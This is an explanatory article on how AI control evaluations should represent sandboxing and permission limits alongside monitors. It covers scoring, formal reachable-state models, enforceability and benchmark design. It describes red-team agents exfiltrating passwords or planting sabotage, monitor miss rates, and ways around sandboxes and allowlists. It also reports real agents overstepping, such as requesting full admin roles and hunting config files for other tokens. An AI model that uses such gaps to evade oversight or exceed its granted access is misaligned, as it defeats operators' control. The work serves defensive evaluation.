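# How to represent sandboxing and permission limits in AI control evaluations

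## What a control evaluation measures, and how containment differs from monitoring

An AI control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI agent, a language model that does work by running commands, editing files and calling other software. The evaluators assume that the agent is trying to cause harm and will get round its operators' precautions if it can, and they measure how often it succeeds. CeSIA's *Control Evaluations*, a section of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes this from capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and propensity evaluations, which measure what it tends to do. Because a control evaluation measures the safeguards, it makes sense even for a model that has never misbehaved.

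In a control evaluation, a blue team chooses the safeguards and a red team directs the agent's attempts to cause harm, for instance by swapping in a model that attacks on purpose. In an early toy version that CeSIA describes, the blue team had GPT-4 solve programming problems, then checked the answers with the weaker but trusted GPT-3.5 and a simulated human reviewer. The red team replaced the original GPT-4 with an attacker that tried to slip malicious code into its solutions. Red teams know every safeguard, can plan for weeks, and face no penalty for a failed attempt, whereas a real agent caught in the act would probably be shut down. Evaluators hope these advantages make the red team's success rate higher than any real agent's, but there is less reason to expect this as models become more capable than the people attacking on their behalf.

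In every run the agent has a main task, the useful work its operators want done, such as fixing a fault in a billing program. In some runs it also has a side task, the harmful outcome that the red team tries to bring about along the way. Copying the billing database's password to an outside server would be exfiltration, the movement of protected data out of the environment. Planting a fault in the program would be sabotage, damage to the work or to the systems the agent can access. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* made this split in 1975. It divided security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it, and unauthorized denial of its use, and counted the last two as sabotage.

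A control evaluation produces two scores. Usefulness is how much of the main work gets done, and how much money, time and human attention it takes. Safety is how rarely the side task succeeds. Evaluators keep the scores separate because either one is trivial to maximise alone. An agent that is never switched on, for example, is perfectly safe but does no work. Stricter oversight may also add little safety for a large increase in cost, and CeSIA gives the example of raising the share of actions that humans audit from 0.1% to 1%. In the same text, CeSIA gives an example of a target a developer might set, which is a probability of exfiltration below 0.1% over the whole life of a deployment. A small test cannot come close to showing that a deployment meets this target. If the red team fails in all of 300 attacked runs, the evaluators can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a success rate above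 about 1% per run.

### Scoring a monitor

Most measurement practices in this field developed around monitors, which are people or programs that rate how suspicious an agent's actions are. Suppose a monitor gives each run a score from 0 to 100, and the blue team flags any run that scores 80 or more. To test the monitor, the evaluators collect 1,000 runs they know are honest, in which the agent did only its main task, and 200 they know are harmful, in which it also attempted the side task. If the blue team flags 10 of the honest runs and 150 of the harmful ones, the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 75%.

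Writing *s* for the score and *t* for the threshold:

false-alarm rate(*t*) = P(*s* ≥ *t* | honest run)

detection rate(*t*) = P(*s* ≥ *t* | harmful run)

Nothing ties the blue team to a threshold of 80. A lower one flags more runs of both kinds, as these invented figures show.

| Threshold | Honest runs flagged, of 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Harmful runs flagged, of 200 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
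| 95 | 1 | 0.1% | 90 | 45% |
| 80 | 10 | 1% | 150 | 75% |
| 60 | 50 | 5% | 180 | 90% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A better monitor has a higher curve, while changing the threshold only moves the blue team to another point on the same curve. The blue team can therefore measure the monitor first and choose a threshold once it knows how many flags its reviewers can read. With 10,000 honest runs a day, a threshold of 80 sends reviewers 100 false alarms and a threshold of 60 sends them 500.

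Real monitors show the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a classifier that checks its coding agent's actions before they run. A fast stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, checks each action that reaches the classifier, and a slower stage reasons about those it flags. Used alone, the fast stage raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 6.6% of 52 real dangerous actions. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

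The 52 dangerous actions came from an agent that was trying to help and overstepped. The two-stage pipeline missed 17% of them but 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, a threefold difference with the same monitor. The 17% is also imprecise, because it represents only about nine misses and its standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In a control evaluation, the red team produces the harmful runs, so a detection rate is always a rate against that red team's attacks.

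The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per run. Anthropic counted single actions, while the worked example above counted whole runs. If each checked action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, and the chances are independent, an honest run of 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic's design limits the disruption because a blocked agent receives the reason and looks for another route, and the system calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

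People can also act as monitors, but they do badly when they are tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where one ordinary permission prompt was replaced by a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This is a company's study of its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so they may have refused less often than they would on a real project. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A detection rate therefore means little without a false-alarm rate.

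### Limits on what an agent can do

Unlike monitoring, containment limits what an agent can do or reach, whatever the agent intends, so nobody has to judge whether a particular action looks suspicious. The main kinds are familiar from ordinary computer administration.

User privileges are the powers of the account under which the agent runs. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the attempt. If the agent's account had lacked the power to assign such roles, the attempt would have failed even without the classifier.

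Limits on files and on the network usually come together. GitLab, whose platform hosts software projects, offers a sandbox in which an agent can write only to its working directory and a temporary folder, and cannot read the folder where a user's SSH keys (login keys for other machines) are normally stored. The sandbox also controls egress, the network traffic that leaves the agent's environment, by refusing any request to a destination that is not on an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. GitLab warns that every service on an allowlist widens what the agent can reach, because that service has connections of its own.

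Blocked commands are harder to specify, since one general-purpose program can do what many specific ones do. When a user turns on auto mode, Anthropic suspends any standing permission that covers a whole script interpreter, because such a permission amounts to running arbitrary code. It concedes that its list of these permissions will always be incomplete. Withheld credentials are easier to specify. One agent in Anthropic's incident log got a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. If the operators had left no other tokens within its reach, the search would have found nothing.

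The classic standard for how tight these limits should be is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", because fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error and leave fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, three US agencies gave similar advice in October 2026. They recommended that operators who train and test highly capable agents limit access to what the intended tasks need, and put network access behind a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway.

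Granting only the necessary permissions requires knowing in advance what the task needs, and with agents that is often a guess. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its own sandboxing tools partly because it is hard to predict which tools a model will need during a long task. A blue team can therefore over-grant, by giving a permission that the task does not need, or under-grant, by refusing one that it needs.

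The two errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default and listing the exceptions, which is how an allowlist works. A mistake in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, and a user soon complains. A mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, which can go unnoticed for a long time in normal use because honest users rarely try the paths that should be forbidden.

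These limits hold only if something enforces them on every request. In computer security, that checkpoint is called a reference monitor. *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes*, a chapter of the US government's "Orange Book" of computer security criteria, traces the idea to a report that James P. Anderson's company produced for the US Air Force in October 1972. Every access must pass through the checkpoint, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse thoroughly. Despite its name, a reference monitor belongs to containment, because it compares a request with a rule and permits or refuses it without rating how suspicious it is. Below, "monitor" on its own means the kind that rates suspicion.

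A monitor and a restriction can both stop a command, but they base the decision on different things. Suppose an agent tries to upload a file to a public website. Anthropic's classifier bases its decision on what the user asked for and what the agent has been doing, so it can allow the upload in one case and block the same upload in another. An allowlist blocks the upload unless the website is on the list, whether the agent is honest or malicious. Some safeguards are harder to place. Anthropic has a category of "hard denies", actions such as sending secrets outside, which the classifier is supposed never to approve. But the classifier can fail to recognise an action as a hard deny, so this safeguard has a miss rate and counts as monitoring.

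Containment is also inconvenient because it involves no judgement. Anthropic rates sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

### The sandbox around the experiment

Evaluators who make an agent attack on purpose need a second barrier, also called a "sandbox", to keep the attack away from real systems. CeSIA therefore advises running the evaluation itself in a sandbox, with limited internet access and safeguards against theft of the model. In the usual arrangement, which AISI's tools follow, the software that runs the evaluation sits outside the sandbox and sends the agent's commands into it. Evaluators choose how much to isolate the agent's tools, the host machine and the network.

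This experiment sandbox protects the outside world from the test. The containment being tested is part of the blue team's proposal for how to run the agent in real use, and the evaluation is meant to measure how well it works. Using the same barrier for both purposes causes problems.

If the evaluators cut all network access to keep the evaluation safe, and the blue team counts that same cut as one of its safeguards, the blue team can no longer loosen it. A run with a modest allowlist, or with no network rule at all, would expose real systems to an agent instructed to attack them. Nobody runs it, so nobody learns how much useful work or harm the cut prevents. Nobody can safely test what happens when the cut fails, either, because a failure during the test would be a real incident. Loosening the restriction anyway to make a test more realistic is also risky. AISI's *Building a more secure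 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) followed a cyber evaluation in which agents with internet access acted against real people.

Even with two walls, evaluators might wrongly conclude that an inner allowlist makes no difference. If the outer wall blocks all egress and the agent has nothing to connect to inside it, main tasks that need the web fail with or without the allowlist, and so does exfiltration. The outer wall therefore hides the allowlist's effect on both the usefulness and safety scores.

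Evaluators can address this by placing the barrier under test inside a second one, with targets for the agent between the two. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* runs the container under test inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that gets out of the container is still isolated from real infrastructure. To test a network rule, evaluators could place stand-in servers inside the outer barrier, such as a copy of a software repository that the main task needs and a machine that simulates an attacker's server. The blue team can then loosen, tighten or remove the inner rule while keeping the outer barrier the same in every run. According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies' practices similarly advise using AI systems to attack control measures only where actions outside the intended scope could not harm critical systems. Stand-in servers make the test less realistic, because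 a handful of them is a poor copy of the internet.

### A restriction has no threshold

When restrictions are kept separate from the monitor, evaluators can vary a restriction and see how both scores change. If a rule that blocks all outbound network traffic except to one software repository is applied to the same 1,000 honest and 200 harmful runs, it might refuse at least one request in 300 of the honest runs. Calling that a 30% false-alarm rate would be misleading, because in some of those runs the agent finds another way and finishes the job a minute later, while in others the whole task is lost. Among the harmful runs, the rule may stop every attempt to send a password to an outside server but have no effect on an attempt to corrupt the billing program. Even when the rule blocks an attempt, no one learns of it unless someone reads the log of refused requests.

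The blue team also can't adjust containment with a single threshold, as it can with monitoring, where a suspicion score ranks every run on one scale. Many allowlists are possible between "one repository" and "the whole internet", and two of them may each permit something that the other refuses, so they can't all be ranked from strict to loose.

Containment and monitoring also fail differently. A monitor misses some share of attacks, and a few hundred runs give a fair estimate of that share. Some protections have a comparable number, which Saltzer and Schroeder called the work factor, the effort needed to get past the mechanism. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, and a computer that tries a million a second gets through all of them in under half a second. But they pointed out that many protection mechanisms allow no such calculation. A systematic attack on these mechanisms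 may be logically impossible, so they fail only through a hardware fault or an implementation mistake. It is very hard to estimate how long an attacker would have to wait or search for one. Two hundred harmful runs in which the rule held are therefore weak evidence that it contains no undiscovered mistake.

The blue team can adjust a monitor's threshold, and the evaluators can measure its error curve. What are the equivalents for a restriction?

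## Writing a restriction as an option for the blue team

A monitor's setting is a single number, but a restriction changes what can happen in the environment, so the blue team needs a description of the environment to write one down. This description usually lists the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the state each action leads to. For example, if an agent copies a password file over a status report, the environment moves from a state where the report is harmless to one where it contains a password.

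The state should include everything that could affect either score. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system by what each agent has seen, the tool calls it is making and its replies. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller state that suits security better. It contains a sensitivity label for the agent's working memory, the agent's privilege level (user or administrator), and sensitivity labels for files and network addresses. Eleven abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading, update this state by fixed rules. For instance, when the agent copies the password file into the report, the report is labelled "sensitive".

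### Permitted actions and reachable states

Write *T*(*s*, *a*) for the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and *s*₀ for the state at the start of a run. A restriction set *p*, the full list of limits in force during one run, then determines two sets:

*A*(*p*) = {(*s*, *a*) : *p* permits action *a* in state *s*}

*R*(*p*) = {*s* : some sequence of actions permitted by *p* leads from *s*₀ to *s*}

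*A*(*p*) pairs each action with a state because permission often depends on what has already happened. For example, an upload may be acceptable until the agent has read a secret.

The restriction affects both scores through *R*(*p*). The agent can complete the main task only if *R*(*p*) contains a state in which the work is finished, and the side task only if it contains a state in which the harm has happened. The blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has, is the damage in the worst state in *R*(*p*).

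A restriction set *q* is stricter than *p* if *A*(*q*) is contained in *A*(*p*). Then *p* also permits every sequence of actions that *q* permits, and each sequence leads to the same states under both, so *R*(*q*) is contained in *R*(*p*). Tightening a restriction set therefore cannot make any new states reachable.

This argument depends on complete enforcement, which means that every access must pass through the check, as a reference monitor requires. If the agent can get the same effect by an unchecked route, *A*(*p*) leaves out an action that the agent can still effectively take. New enforcement software can also introduce faults. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that standard isolation tools held up across the company's products, while an allowlist proxy the company built itself failed.

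*R*(*p*) also has to leave out the agent's own memory, because an agent that meets a refusal learns something, which puts it in a state it could not have reached without the restriction. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, treats a blocked call as having no external effect and separately analyses how the refusal changes the agent's next proposals. An agent that fails on one route may try another that it would otherwise have ignored, so harm could in principle become more frequent even as *R*(*p*) shrinks. Ray shows that the trade-off between safety and usefulness with a gate in use cannot always be determined from recordings of runs without one, so a new restriction set needs new runs, unlike a new threshold.

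Nobody can list every state of a real computer, so evaluators can only bound *R*(*p*). Any state that an agent reaches in a test is in *R*(*p*), so red-team runs give a lower bound. An abstract model that includes every reachable state and some unreachable ones gives an upper bound. Sistla and colleagues write their policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and can prove, for example, that a policy never allows network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. The proof is about the model, and applies to the real machine only if the tracing software and the operating system work as assumed.

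The notation also makes over-grants and under-grants more precise. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. An over-grant is then a permitted action outside that set, and an under-grant is a refused action inside it. The minimal set is hard to know in advance, and there may be more than one. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents under progressively stricter operating-system limits. They point out that an agent whose usual source of statistics packages is blocked can install the same packages from another source on the allowlist. Refusing a permission is therefore an under-grant only if it leaves no permitted way to finish the task.

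### Describing a command by its effect

A list of forbidden commands is not enough to define a restriction, because whether a command should be allowed can depend on what the files contain when it runs. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a public status report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. The second upload should fail because the file now contains the confidential inventory, but a rule that looks only at the command has to treat both uploads alike.

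Different commands can also have the same effect. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, notes that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the people who write it have identified every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A blue team should therefore write "send data to a server outside this list" rather than name a particular upload program.

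Someone then has to find out what a command will do. Sistla and colleagues' system, Tether, runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. Tether infers the abstract actions from these records. If the policy permits them all, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

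Tether infers data flow cautiously. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even if the script wrote something unrelated. On two benchmarks of coding agents, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the in-scope honest runs. The scope leaves out attacks through databases and background programs that Tether cannot trace in detail, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, so the perfect score applies only to attacks that its model can represent. The wrongly blocked runs show that a restriction can cause false alarms when software has to infer an action's effect.

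### Four encodings

The simplest way to encode a limit is to remove the action it forbids. If the blue team doesn't want the agent to release software to customers, the evaluators can delete the release tool from the agent's list of tools. The test environment then doesn't have to handle refused calls, but the evaluators do have to block every other way the agent could release software. Removal misrepresents a deployment in which the tool is visible but fails when used, because there the agent can waste time on the tool and leave refused attempts in a log for a monitor to read.

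Two encodings of a restriction can permit the same effects and still produce different behaviour. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports a small comparison of two interfaces that applied the same rules when an action was about to run, but one let the agent propose a much wider range of actions. Neither allowed a forbidden effect, but with the wider interface the number of blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84 over four episodes.

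Operating systems usually let an agent attempt a restricted action but change its effect. On a read-only disk, an agent can still try to write to a file, but the file doesn't change and the agent gets an error. Representing a restriction this way requires real enforcement with realistic errors. In Davidovich and colleagues' tool, Boundary-Bench, a blocked website returns the standard web error 403, and a connection that avoids the proxy fails with a connection-refused error. A write to a protected folder returns the error for a read-only file system, and an attempt to change the firewall returns "operation not permitted".

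A test that returns errors instantly can understate how much a limit slows programs down. Some real firewalls silently drop traffic, so programs wait until they time out, and the test would miss that delay. Evaluators can also credit a limit with protection it doesn't offer. Boundary-Bench's read-only folders prevent tampering but leave their contents readable, so they don't keep the files confidential.

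A blue team can also withhold a credential or an observation. Without a credential, the agent can still contact a service, but the service rejects its requests. The evaluators have to search the environment for every copy of the credential, and if the main task needs the service, they must supply a trusted program that uses the credential on the agent's behalf. This encoding tends to make the restriction look more effective than it would be in practice, because a freshly built test machine contains only the secrets that the evaluators put there, while a real workstation may hold forgotten tokens that have accumulated over years.

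Withholding an observation is a weaker restriction because the agent can still take every action. An agent that cannot see a file's name can still guess it, or may know it from training. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, assume that a coding agent may have learned how a published benchmark grades its work. They keep the expected answers in a separate trusted grader and treat the whole environment where the agent's code runs as compromised. A control evaluation needs the same separation in every restriction set. Otherwise a loose set might let the agent change its own score, and the evaluators would mistake that for extra usefulness. The separation seems practical, because Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 existing tasks, and the converted tasks' grades agreed with the original ones on 98.7% of attempts.

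### Permissions on request

The remaining encoding grants access on request and revokes it afterwards. Santos-Grueiro's system, Portico, works this way. In a small example programming task, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one file to another. At the start, the agent can use only the first file, its test and the program that runs the test. It asks to read some packaging notes, and Portico refuses because the task's written contract never allows access to them. It then asks for the second file, which the contract allows on request. Portico issues temporary permissions to read and edit that file, and cancels them when the tests pass. A later attempt to reuse a cancelled permission fails.

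In this encoding, a request is an action, and the state includes the permissions currently in force. *R*(*p*) has to include everything the agent could reach by asking, since a red team will ask for whatever it can get. Revoking a permission limits what the agent can do from then on, but does not undo what it has already changed or read. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, therefore make some labels permanent for a session, so an agent that has read sensitive data still counts as having read it after its access ends.

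Portico tested revocation against a system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. Portico refused all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other system allowed all ten. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but gives little evidence of how often an agent would try to reuse a permission, or how much damage it would do.

The test environment also needs a way to answer the requests. Portico follows rules a person wrote for the task, so its decisions are only as good as those rules. If human users answer instead, the evaluators have to model their inattention. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's usage data. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, but a simulated approver who studies every request would still make the restriction look more effective than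 it is.

Parkinson and colleagues propose to make requests expensive. An agent holds a small amount of access at rest, borrows more for a limited time, and pays for it from a budget. As an illustration, they weight read access at 1, write access at 3 and administrative access at 9. The price also rises as a session approaches a forbidden combination, for which their example is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. If φ is the fraction of the combination already present, the multiplier is

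*s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three elements is present and 3 when two are. The system always refuses the third. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would respond sensibly to these multipliers. A red team's agent has no reason to save its budget, so in a control evaluation only the enforced limits would offer protection.

### Rules that no runtime check can enforce

A blue team can write rules that no runtime check can enforce. Schneider worked out the limits of mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule, a class that includes reference monitors and firewalls. Such a mechanism has information only about what has happened so far in the run, not about what will happen later or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

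Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only "safety properties", a technical term unrelated to the safety score. A rule of this kind has to meet three conditions:

- It must be possible to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- If the beginning of a run breaks the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

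Access control meets all three, because the violation occurs at the moment of a forbidden operation. The rule "send nothing after reading the secret file" also meets all three, and the check only has to track whether the agent has read the file.

A rule that no information about the password may leave the environment fails the first condition. A message reveals information about the password if it would have been different with a different password, and a single run can't show that. The blue team can instead use a stricter rule that implies the one it wants, such as forbidding all messages after the agent has read the password. That rule is enforceable, but it also blocks harmless messages.

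Rules about availability have a different problem. Suppose the blue team wants to guarantee that the agent never permanently shuts customers out of the billing system. Service could always return later, so no finite part of the run breaks the rule. Setting a limit of 60 seconds turns the rule into a safety property, but one that a check can't enforce, because the 60 seconds can still run out after the agent is stopped.

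Ray extends the analysis to agents whose actions are irreversible. A gate that decides whether to allow each payment before it is sent cannot enforce the rule "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation." The gate cannot take back a payment if no confirmation follows, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation. A mechanism that held the payment until the confirmation appeared could enforce the rule.

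Other rules have the right form but depend on a judgement. One of Ray's examples forbids an assistant from emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Checking the recipient is easy, but only a fallible judge can decide what counts as personal information. "Never write a harmful line into the billing program" likewise requires a judge to decide what is harmful. Like Anthropic's hard denies, such rules count as monitoring even if the judge's verdicts block actions automatically.

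A blue team can build a restriction set from separately written limits, as long as each is enforceable. Schneider showed that mechanisms running together enforce all of their limits at once, so the actions permitted under two limits are those that both permit.

### Prompt, agent software or operating system

How much a rule restricts an agent depends on what enforces it. An instruction in the agent's prompt removes nothing from *A*(*p*). Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied personal assistants that keep security guidance in text files. Only the language model acts on this guidance, and later text can override it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that a prohibition in a prompt does not create isolation. Such an instruction may help an honest agent avoid pointless attempts, but a red team's agent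 will ignore it, so the blue team should not count it as a restriction.

The software around the model can check each tool call before running it. Its rules can be detailed, because they can refer to things like individual invoices or bug reports, but they cover only the calls that pass through it. The software also needs protection from the agent. Pirch and colleagues found that all four assistants they tested checked file access at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text. Privilege separation, a principle from operating systems, is meant to keep such functions apart so that compromising one does not compromise the other.

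An operating system can enforce a limit on every program that the agent starts. In Boundary-Bench, each new program inherits the restrictions of the one that launched it. But operating system limits apply to files, accounts and connections, which Schneider calls a coarse basis for deciding the minimum access a task needs. For example, an operating system can make the billing folder read-only, but it has no permission setting for a single customer's invoice.

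*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) follows one refused request from the human instruction to the audit record and shows that the outcome depends on where the checkpoint is. Evaluators should therefore record which layer enforces each limit in *p*, and count two restriction sets with the same wording as different options if different layers enforce them.

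### Checks before each run

A restriction that silently fails to load would make both scores unreliable, since the agent would have access that the evaluators believe it lacks. A restriction that blocks too much would make the main task look harder than it is. Boundary-Bench tests for both errors in every sandbox before the agent starts. Some probes attempt forbidden operations to confirm they fail, others try known ways around the limits, and a third group checks that permitted operations still work. If a required probe gives the wrong result, the tool discards the sandbox and builds another. It also removes all traces of the probes so the agent doesn't find them.

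*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds three checks for permissions granted on request. The evaluators should confirm that the ordinary account cannot make the prohibited change, that the account with extra permission can, and that this second account still cannot carry out neighbouring destructive actions. Without the last check, a temporary permission to edit one table might cover the whole database without the evaluators noticing.

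Discarding failed sandboxes is right for measuring the effect of a working restriction, but it hides how often the restriction fails to load. A deployment that used the same set-up software without the probes would run with those failures. Evaluators should record how many sandboxes they discard and why. The probes also miss any route that nobody thought to list.

### What to fix in advance

The evaluators have to decide who knows the restrictions. Sistla and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole policy but cannot alter it, which is sensible for a red team. The evaluators must decide separately what the honest agent knows. Boundary-Bench doesn't tell its agents the limits, so they discover each one when it blocks them. An operator who lists the limits in the prompt might lose less work, and the evaluators should do whatever the real deployment would do.

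They also have to decide whether the limits vary by task. Davidovich and colleagues used one allowlist of 205 domains for all 89 tasks in their benchmark. The benchmark's own solutions relied on 30 domains, only nine of which were on the list. The researchers deliberately left out the other 21 to avoid fitting the list to the tasks. Santos-Grueiro instead wrote a contract for each task. A contract written by someone who has seen the solution will score well on both usefulness and safety, but it relies on knowledge that an operator rarely has. If the blue team may tailor its limits to each task, it should do so from the task description alone.

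A restriction must also specify whether the agent sees a bare error or an explanation after a refusal, and whether the run continues or ends. Schneider's theory assumes that the mechanism stops the program, but he notes that it could instead report the violation and let the program choose another step. Ending the run is harsh on an honest agent that made a mistake, but letting the run continue gives an attacking agent another attempt and some information about the limits.

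Finally, the evaluation should account for each option's drawbacks. Lost work on the main task will show up in the usefulness score, but the hours that people spend writing allowlists and answering requests won't appear unless the evaluators count them. Some restrictions reduce the attention people need to give the agent. When Anthropic added a sandbox to its coding agent, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could work inside the sandbox without asking. But isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Anthropic's desktop agent found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A blue team that chooses this kind of isolation should have to do without live monitoring in the test as well.

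### Three restriction sets in use

Anthropic's products are examples of complete sets of restrictions. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container, a lightweight isolated environment. Files last only for the session, and the agent can't access the user's own computer. These restrictions limit the damage the agent could do to a small area, but they also narrow the range of work it can do.

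Claude Code is a coding agent that runs on the user's machine. Its sandbox lets it read files, write inside the project folder, and use the network only with permission. Anthropic relies partly on the user for safety, reasoning that a programmer can usually judge a command. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits on each command. A persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command without them.

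Cowork, the desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. On the user's computer, the virtual machine can access only the folder that the user has selected and a settings folder. The user can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. Login details stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a session token that has narrower permissions and can be revoked separately from the user's own.

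These designs are a real example of restriction sets that cannot be ranked from loose to strict. Cowork's virtual machine hides most of the user's files, while Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read them. But the sandbox is stricter about the network, where it denies access by default. The virtual machine allows traffic to services on an allowlist, which in effect lets the agent use every function of those services.

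The name of a design also gives too little information about the limits. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so a failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's control program outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved locally installed tool servers outside, where the virtual machine's limits no longer apply to them. Each version could be called "a virtual machine", but *A*(*p*) differs between them.

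### One coding task in full

In an invented version of the billing task, the agent has to correct a rounding fault in invoice.py and will discover that a shared file, currency.py, also needs a small change. In some runs it also has a side task, either to send the billing database's password to an attacker's server or to leave a fault that undercharges certain customers. Stand-in servers represent the package repository, the production system and the attacker's server. The state consists of the program's files, the contents of the servers, the secrets the agent has read and the permissions in force.

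| Action, by effect | Limit and encoding | What the agent sees | Check before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the program's files | None | The contents | A read succeeds |
| Change invoice.py | None | A normal write | A trial write succeeds |
| Change the tests | Changed effect: read-only | A read-only error | A trial write fails |
| Change currency.py | On request, revoked when the tests pass | An approval, or a reason for refusal | A write succeeds only while the permission lasts |
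| Download packages | None for the repository | A normal download | A download succeeds |
| Send data to another server | Changed effect: refused connection | A connection error | A connection to the attacker's server fails |
| Log in to the billing database | Withheld credential; the tests use invented records | A login error | A search finds no copy of the password |
| Release to production | Removed action | No release tool | A direct attempt at release fails |

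If enforcement is complete, *R*(*p*) under this restriction set contains no state in which the attacker's server holds the password. The agent has no password to send and no connection to the server, and either limit alone would be enough. The harmful state therefore stays unreachable if the blue team restores the password but leaves the connection blocked. A test in which both limits always work will show no difference between the option with both limits and the option with only the blocked connection.

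The agent needs to change invoice.py to do its job, and the same permission lets it plant the undercharging fault. Any set of restrictions that leaves the main task possible through that file also leaves this sabotage possible. The limits on currency.py still reduce the places where the agent can hide a fault and the time it has to do so, and the read-only tests stop it from altering the evidence.

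Even in this small task, the blue team could allow changes to currency.py always, on request or never, and could open the network to all the stand-in servers, only the repository or none. It could also supply or withhold the password, lock or unlock the tests, and keep or remove the release tool. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 restriction sets. Comparing them all, with 1,000 honest and 200 harmful runs each, would take 86,400 runs, whereas one batch of 1,200 recorded runs is enough to draw a monitor's whole curve.

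## Choosing tasks, harms and permissions that make the test informative

Evaluators would learn nothing about password theft from most of those 86,400 runs. The agent can send the billing password to the attacker's server only if the blue team both supplies the password and opens the network to all the stand-in servers, and only 12 of the 72 restriction sets do both. Under the other 60, an attempt can succeed only if the enforcement fails or the agent finds a route that nobody listed, so the evaluators know the safety score before they start.

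If a restriction removes something a side task requires, no red team can complete that task, so the safety score will be perfect regardless of the red team's skill. Similarly, a restriction will appear to have no effect on usefulness if no main task needs the permission it removes. For example, banning web access won't lower usefulness in a test where every main task involves only local files, but it might ruin a deployment where agents have to look things up online.

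Existing benchmarks contain both problems. *AgentDojo* (2024) tests assistants that use banking, email and similar tools on data containing planted instructions meant to redirect them. One of its defences is a tool filter, in which a language model picks the tools the task needs before the agent starts, and the agent gets no others. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results on 76 of the tasks. The filter cut attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it.

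A rough calculation suggests that the pairing of tasks with attacks determined much of this result, which looks like an almost perfect restriction with no drawbacks. Many AgentDojo tasks only read data, while the attacks need to write it, and the task's own tools are enough to carry out the attack in only 17% of the test cases. If attacks succeeded at their usual rate of 45.7% in those cases and never in the others, overall success would be 0.17 × 45.7%, or about 7.8%, which is within the 95% interval around the measured figure (4.0% to 9.3%). The estimate is rough because the 17% describes the whole benchmark.

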